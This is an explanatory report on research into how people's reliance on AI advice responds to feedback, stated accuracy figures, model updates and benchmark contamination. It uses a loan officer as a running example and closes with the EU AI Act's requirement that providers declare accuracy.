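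Feedback can have this effect because even a good rule sometimes fails, and feedback shows each failure. Someone who follows a 70% accurate rule has an 83% chance of seeing it fail at least once in the first five cases. She may then change her approach, although no other approach would do better. If she overrides the rule on a random fifth of cases, her expected accuracy falls to 62%. A summary showing that the rule got 70% and she got 62% might discourage her from overriding it, since it would not draw her attention to any particular failure.

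In another experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people picked baseball's most valuable player for each of 19 seasons, with a rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less and did worse, but were more confident. Expertise can therefore make users less willing to accept any kind of feedback on a decision aid.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback on every answer with explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated the probability that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, saw an AI's estimate and revised their own. Some then learned the outcome. Some also saw which factors most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple.

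Ahn and colleagues measured reliance as the weight people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 55% after the AI says 70% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback reliably raised this weight, but explanations did not. Feedback improved people's accuracy much less than it increased their reliance, and the improvement was significant in only one of the two experiments. The results for people who saw no explanations suggest why accuracy improved so much less than reliance increased.

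| | No feedback | Feedback on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that became more accurate | 57% | 57% |
| Average reduction in error on those estimates | 31% | 43% |
| Share of estimates that became less accurate | 21% | 23% |
| Average increase in error on those estimates | 62% | 72% |
| Overall reduction in error | 14.6% | 18.5% |

People with feedback made bigger changes to their estimates but did not improve a larger share of them. The bigger changes helped more when the AI pointed in the right direction and hurt more when it did not. People with feedback came out slightly ahead because the AI was usually better than they were. Ten couples may be too few to learn where an AI goes wrong.

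Participants with feedback also reacted to single results. If following the AI had just made an estimate worse, they gave its next piece of advice less weight, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. Participants without feedback showed no such drop. A feedback round would prevent most of these reactions because users would not know which advice had made their estimates worse.

Feedback can also reduce reliance overall. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues had 493 people predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Those who learned the outcome of each of the first 15 cases followed the AI less on the next 15. In one comparison, they agreed with it 66% of the time instead of 76%. This may have been sensible, because the AI was right only about half the time on ten of the first 15 cases. In those ten, two models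 gave opposite predictions, and the researchers chose which one to show each person based on how often they wanted the AI to agree with that person.

Like Lu and Yin, Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement, but they found only weak signs that more agreement increased reliance, and only among people without feedback. More agreement also made those people more confident in their own predictions. The researchers excluded 369 of their 862 recruits for failing attention checks, so the results may not hold for less attentive users.

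### When the adviser is always wrong

Feedback on every answer made the most difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whose chatbots argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. In the largest version, with 420 students, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which the student had answered correctly with great confidence. Some students saw only a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer instead of having a conversation.

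| Chatbot's first four answers | Feedback after each question? | Students who adopted its wrong answer after a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, students did not follow the chatbot with the good record more than the one with the bad record. They followed the one with the bad record more, by 10 points, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier version with 128 students, which ended with a question they had felt unsure about, gave the same result. The chatbot persuaded about 90% of them whether or not it had been right before.

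With feedback, students learned to resist a chatbot that was always wrong. They also learned to believe one that had always been right, and it then talked two-thirds of them out of a correct answer they had felt sure of. Their trust was reasonable given its perfect record, but it made them more likely to follow the chatbot in a case where it was wrong. A feedback round showing "4 out of 4" would presumably carry the same risk.

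In the earlier version, the students without feedback did rate the chatbot that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the others, but this did not change what they did on the last question. On the first question, before any chatbot had a record, students were also harder to persuade of a false answer than of a true one. They could sometimes tell that an argument was bad without concluding that its source was unreliable.

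These results seem to conflict with those of Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants learned to distinguish good human advisers from bad ones without feedback. But that evidence is less firm than it appears, because the differences in trust ratings among participants without feedback went in the expected direction but did not quite reach significance.

Jones and colleagues also designed their questions so that students could not judge the chatbot by whether it agreed with answers they were sure of. The chatbot agreed with each student on two of the first four questions, and the student's own confident answers were right on two of them. Lu and Yin instead held a model's accuracy at 70% and varied how often it agreed with people, and people relied on it more when it agreed with them more often. Together, the experiments suggest that people without feedback respond to agreement and not to accuracy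 itself.

A feedback round after the fourth question could have told the students in Jones and colleagues' study what they needed to know. If a chatbot has been wrong every time, a score of "0 out of 4" is as informative about its accuracy as four separate corrections. The students would have learned this later, though, after accepting some of the wrong answers.

### How often rounds should come

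None of these experiments compared a feedback round every ten tasks with one every 50 while keeping the tasks and the AI the same. The closest evidence concerns people's confidence in their own answers. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 questions in each of 3 to 11 sessions and got extensive feedback on their calibration after each one. The first session improved calibration, and later sessions added little.

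That suggests that one thorough round can be more useful than several brief ones, at least for learning about oneself. It may not apply to learning about an AI, because people have less direct insight into an AI's accuracy than into their own. The students in Liang and colleagues' experiment kept changing how often they asked for help over six blocks, but all of them received summaries, so practice alone could have caused the change.

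A designer can at least calculate how much reliability is lost by choosing shorter blocks of tasks between feedback rounds. Suppose an AI is either 90% or 60% accurate, and a user decides after the first round whether to keep following it. If the round comes after 10 tasks and she stops when the AI got seven or fewer right, she would drop the worse AI 83% of the time and the better one 7% of the time. If it comes after 20 tasks and she stops at 15 or fewer right, the figures are 95% and 4%. The longer block makes her choice more reliable, but she will have done ten more tasks with what may be the worse AI.

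She could also get feedback in short rounds and add up the results herself, or the screen could show a running total next to the latest score. That would give her early warning of a very bad AI without encouraging her to judge a reasonable one on ten cases. When outcomes are slow, as with loan repayments, the designer may not be able to choose the timing.

### Which answers were wrong

Feedback rounds that report only totals can teach people how much to rely on an AI in general, but not when to override it. Lu and Yin cite earlier research in which feedback on individual tasks helped people understand when a model was likely to make mistakes.

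A feedback round could list the wrong answers as well as give the total, because whoever calculates the total must already know which answers were right. However, Lu and Yin mention privacy as one reason why only totals may be available. A list would work best if it showed each case again with the loan officer's own first answer, because she is unlikely to remember an application from last spring.

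The list would help if the errors follow a pattern that she can recognise, because she could use the pattern to choose which predictions to override. If the errors are random, she may see patterns that are not there and start overriding good advice, as people did with the honours rule. In that case she would do better with only the total.

A feedback round can include only outcomes that someone observed, whether it gives them as a list or a total, so the officer would still learn nothing from it about the applicants she refused.

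## How long does accuracy information guide people, and when does it go out of date?

Suppose a loan officer reads in January that a model is 90% accurate. By June, the figure may no longer matter much to her because she has seen enough results to form her own view of the model. She may have forgotten the figure or stopped looking at it. Or she may still believe it after changes in the applicants or the software have made it wrong.

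These cases need different responses. If she now relies on good evidence instead of the stated figure, nothing needs fixing. If she has forgotten the figure, a reminder should help. But if the model's accuracy has fallen to 80%, reminding her of the stated 90% would do harm, and somebody has to test the model again.

### Telling displacement from forgetting

In the speed-dating experiments, stated accuracy had less influence after workers saw a screen of results. Forgetting cannot explain the change, because Yin and colleagues repeated the stated figure with every prediction. It is more likely that workers relied on the new evidence instead of the figure than that they stopped reading a line they had already seen 20 times. If they had stopped reading it, the figure should have lost influence whatever the screen showed, but in one experiment its influence survived a perfect score and became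 undetectable after a score of 55%.

People can forget accuracy figures even within one session, as some of Loconte and colleagues' participants seem to have done. To measure how much forgetting affects reliance, researchers would have to vary both how often people see the figure and whether they see results. In each of the following conditions, half the users would read that the AI is 60% accurate and half that it is 90% accurate, and the researchers would track the difference in reliance between the two groups.

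| When users see the figure | Do they see results? | Likely reason if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | No | Forgetting |
| With every answer | No | Fading attention, or users' own guesses about the AI |
| With every answer | Yes | Mostly displacement |
| Once, at the start | Yes | Forgetting and displacement together |

The second condition is necessary because users who aren't told whether the AI was right still form opinions of it, for example from how often it agrees with them. Researchers could study outdated figures by changing the AI's accuracy halfway through an experiment, leaving the stated figure unchanged and seeing whether users notice.

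A study that showed each person the accuracy figure on some tasks and hid it on others would understate the figure's effect, because someone who read "90%" on task 3 still knows it on task 4. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) analyses this carry-over for algorithmic advice itself. Of the 274 randomised trials it reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

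One of their models describes a person who becomes more inclined to agree with an algorithm as she gets used to it. On decisions where she sees its advice,

chance of agreeing = chance without advice + immediate effect + habit effect × share of recent decisions with advice

Suppose a decision-maker would agree with the algorithm 60% of the time without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice immediately adds 10 points, and the habit of always getting it adds another 20. If she always gets advice, she agrees 90% of the time, a rise of 30 points. In a trial that tosses a coin before each decision, she gets advice on only half of them, so habit adds only 10 points. The measured rise would then be 20 points, and an organisation that gave her advice on every decision would get more agreement than it expected from the trial.

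Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead of decisions. Some people would always get advice, some would never get it, and others would start or stop getting it at staggered times. Researchers could use the same design with an accuracy figure instead of advice, and measure how long the figure kept affecting people after they stopped seeing it. The estimates would be noisier, because each comparison uses only some of the participants.

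### After hours, days and weeks

There is little direct evidence on how long an accuracy figure influences people. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers measure reliance and the match between trust and accuracy immediately after people have used an AI. It also describes newer work that follows people for longer, including a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognising its imperfections. That study is evidence that trust can grow, but it doesn't show how long people are guided by an accuracy figure.

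The experiments of Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which lasted two and four days, come closest to showing how long accuracy information guides people. People given too low a figure for the aid's accuracy kept misjudging it, while those given too high a figure did not. Forgetting alone does not explain this difference, because both groups used the same aid, and anyone who forgot the figure would have only their experience to go on. The low figure seems to have affected people's beliefs in a way that experience did not undo.

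Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, tracked people's behaviour for about 80 minutes after they had read a description of an automated system. Sixty younger and 60 older adults ran a simulated warehouse, matching packages to a list while the system told them when a truck was full. They could look inside the truck themselves, but this interrupted the matching. One group had read that the system was well proven and should make no errors, another that it was an untested prototype that would perform at a low level, and a third had read a more neutral description. None of the descriptions gave a percentage. The system was right 90% of the time for the first three roughly 20-minute blocks.

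In the first block, younger adults depended on the system 58% of the time after the favourable description and 40.5% after the unfavourable one, a large gap (*d* of about 0.7). Among older adults, the gap was only about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

The experiment by Mayer and colleagues can't show whether the effect of the descriptions fades with experience or stays the same. They found no significant effect in later blocks and concluded that it apparently disappears with experience. But when the system announced a full truck, younger adults with the favourable description complied more often than those with the unfavourable one, by about 16 percentage points in the first block, 15.5 in the second and 10.5 in the third. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of such a gap is about 10 points, which is larger than the decline between the first and third blocks.

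Half the participants used a system whose only errors were false alarms, and the other half used one whose only errors were missing full trucks. Younger adults complied less with the system that gave false alarms, and this gap grew from 21 points in the first block to 31 in the second and 36.5 in the third. By the third block, the type of error they had experienced affected their behaviour far more than the description they had read.

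The longest studies are about driving. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis, examines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car in front but cannot handle every situation. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km in a simulator three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another had read one that left out its problems, and a third had read one that included problems that never occurred. These descriptions resemble warnings about an AI's weak spots more than an overall accuracy figure.

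All three groups' understanding of the system moved towards the correct description. Drivers who had read about the real problems trusted the system more over time, even though they experienced those problems. Drivers who met the same problems without warning trusted it less and less. Drivers who had been warned about problems that never occurred were already less alert to them on the second drive.

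In the other study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on real roads ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Limitations they had read about but not encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system.

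These drivers may have forgotten the warnings, or they may have concluded from several uneventful drives that the problems were not worth worrying about. Neither study can separate these explanations. Drivers in the simulator who discarded a warning about a non-existent problem were right to do so, but the limitations described in the manual were real.

A loan officer could forget a warning in the same way. If a model is weak on a kind of application that makes up 1% of her work, there is a 37% chance that none of her next 100 applications will be of that kind. By the time one arrives, she may no longer remember the warning. This is a reason to show warnings beside the cases they apply to, as Cabrera and colleagues did, instead of only in the instructions.

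The thesis recommends periodic reminders of a system's limitations, for example on the car's display, but neither driving study tested them. It is still unclear how much reminders would help and whether they should come weekly or monthly.

### Beliefs that do not move

A figure can also keep its influence when people get feedback but do not revise their beliefs. In the earlier experiment with three kinds of task, people adjusted their estimates of an AI's accuracy by about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. That average could equally describe someone who always moves 5 points when she should move 10, or someone who moves the full 10 points half the time and not at all otherwise.

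Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the 7,200 estimates from those 240 people to distinguish between these patterns. After feedback, 67% of estimates did not change. When people did change an estimate, they moved it 0.95 points for every point that Bayes' rule required.

If people had changed a random third of their estimates, the overall figure would have been about 0.31 (0.33 × 0.95) instead of 0.49. It was higher because they were more likely to respond when the feedback surprised them. Someone who expects an AI to be right 90% of the time is off by 10 points when it is right and by 90 points when it is wrong. The researchers estimate that the odds of this person changing their expectation are nearly three times as high when the AI is wrong. People also changed their estimates somewhat more often early on, about 37% of the time in each of the first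 three trials of a task and about 31% after that.

People gave their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, and someone whose belief drops from 80% to 78% may not bother to report it. An unchanged estimate therefore does not prove that the person's belief stayed the same. Looking only at the estimates that moved also selects the larger changes, so Biswas and colleagues do not claim that people learn almost perfectly once they notice the evidence.

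Rounding seems unlikely to explain why some people never changed an estimate in all 30 trials, though, because their estimates had plenty of room to improve. They were wrong by 29.5 points on average at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The feedback had been equally surprising for both groups. Some of the people who never changed an estimate may still have changed their minds without reporting it. One way to check would be to see whether they began delegating differently.

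It matters to designers whether users ignore feedback or are only weakly influenced by it, because more results of the same kind may do little for users who ignore them. Biswas and colleagues suggest cumulative summaries or prompts to reflect, but did not test them. The questions people answered from memory in Sieck and Arkes's feedback round are one prompt that did change behaviour.

### Trust as a hidden state

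Trust may also change in jumps. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat it as a hidden state, something that researchers cannot observe directly but can infer from whether a person accepts the AI's advice. Their model has three parts:

- a probability that a user starts with low, medium or high trust
- a probability of moving from one level to another after each task, which depends on the current task and on the feedback from the previous one
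- a probability of accepting the AI's advice at each level of trust

The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 people who judged whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of 20 tasks, and participants learned the correct answer after each task. The model predicted participants' individual choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh the likely gains and losses of following the AI.

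In such a model, a user's next level of trust depends on the current level and not on how the user reached it. An accuracy figure that the user reads once can therefore affect only the starting level, and its influence must fade. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two levels of trust, and that 80% of users who read a high figure start with high trust, compared with 40% of those who read a low one. After each task, 90% of users with high trust keep it and 10% of those with low trust move up. The 40-point gap then shrinks by a fifth with every task, to 13 points after five tasks and 4 after ten, even though no user has forgotten the figure or compared it with the results. If trust is more stable, so that 95% keep high trust and 5% move up, the gap after ten tasks is still 14 points.

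Li and colleagues found that trust was slightly more stable when wrong answers cost participants more. A first impression might therefore also last longer when the stakes are high, but this is only a prediction, because they did not vary what people read about the AI's accuracy.

Correct advice mostly helped maintain trust and did little to raise it. People with high trust who had accepted the AI's last answer were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay at that level if the answer was right than if it was wrong. Only people who had rejected the answer seemed slightly more likely to move to higher trust when it was right.

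The researchers warn that the model may not apply when people get no immediate feedback, because feedback helps move users between levels. So it can't show how long a loan officer who waits months for outcomes will keep trusting an accuracy figure.

### Figures that stop being true

A stated accuracy can become false even if the model doesn't change. For example, if a model is less accurate for self-employed applicants and self-employment grows in the area a branch serves, the overall figure becomes too high.

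An update can make an accuracy figure obsolete immediately. Suppose a new version is right on 92 of 100 test cases instead of 90, because it fixes seven old mistakes and makes five new ones. Its accuracy has hardly changed, but an officer who had learned where the old version failed will now override some correct answers and miss the new errors. A track record that continues across versions would not show this change in errors. A designer can at least show the version and test date beside the figure, and start a separate record after each major update.

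Users may not notice such changes themselves. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback while the reliability of an automated aid changed from one block of tasks to the next. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust. Their performance followed the later changes in reliability, but their trust did not.

An organisation that learns the outcomes can watch for a decline more systematically. Suppose it checks 100 predictions each month from a model with a stated accuracy of 90%, and raises an alarm whenever 84 or fewer are right. If the accuracy has dropped to 80%, the alarm has an 87% chance of going off each month. If the accuracy is still 90%, the chance is 4%, which means a false alarm about once every two years. But if the model predicts whether loans will be repaid, and that takes a year to find out, the alarm will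 come a year late.

### Tests that wear out

A test can stop measuring what it used to. Test problems on the public internet can end up in a later model's training data, and then they are no longer new to the model. A model that can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 100 of a test's 500 problems would get those 100 right and 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. Errors in the test can instead lower the score. If the automatic checks for a tenth of the problems reject correct solutions, even a perfect model that had memorised nothing would score only 90%.

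SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, had both faults. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A programmer who chose an assistant by its score could not easily have known how far these faults had raised or lowered it, and reminding her of the score would not have helped.

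### A legal duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to declare their systems' levels of accuracy in the instructions for use. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists accuracy among the obligations for these systems, along with human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), so the rules will cover a model like the loan officer's.

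The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment now in force, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Leaseurope gives the date for high-risk AI embedded in products as 2 August 2028.

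The instructions for use go to the organisation that deploys a system, so a loan officer will see the declared accuracy only if her bank passes it on. The figure may also be old. If it takes two years to establish whether a loan will be repaid, the accuracy a provider declares in December 2027 can only be based on loans made in 2025 or earlier.
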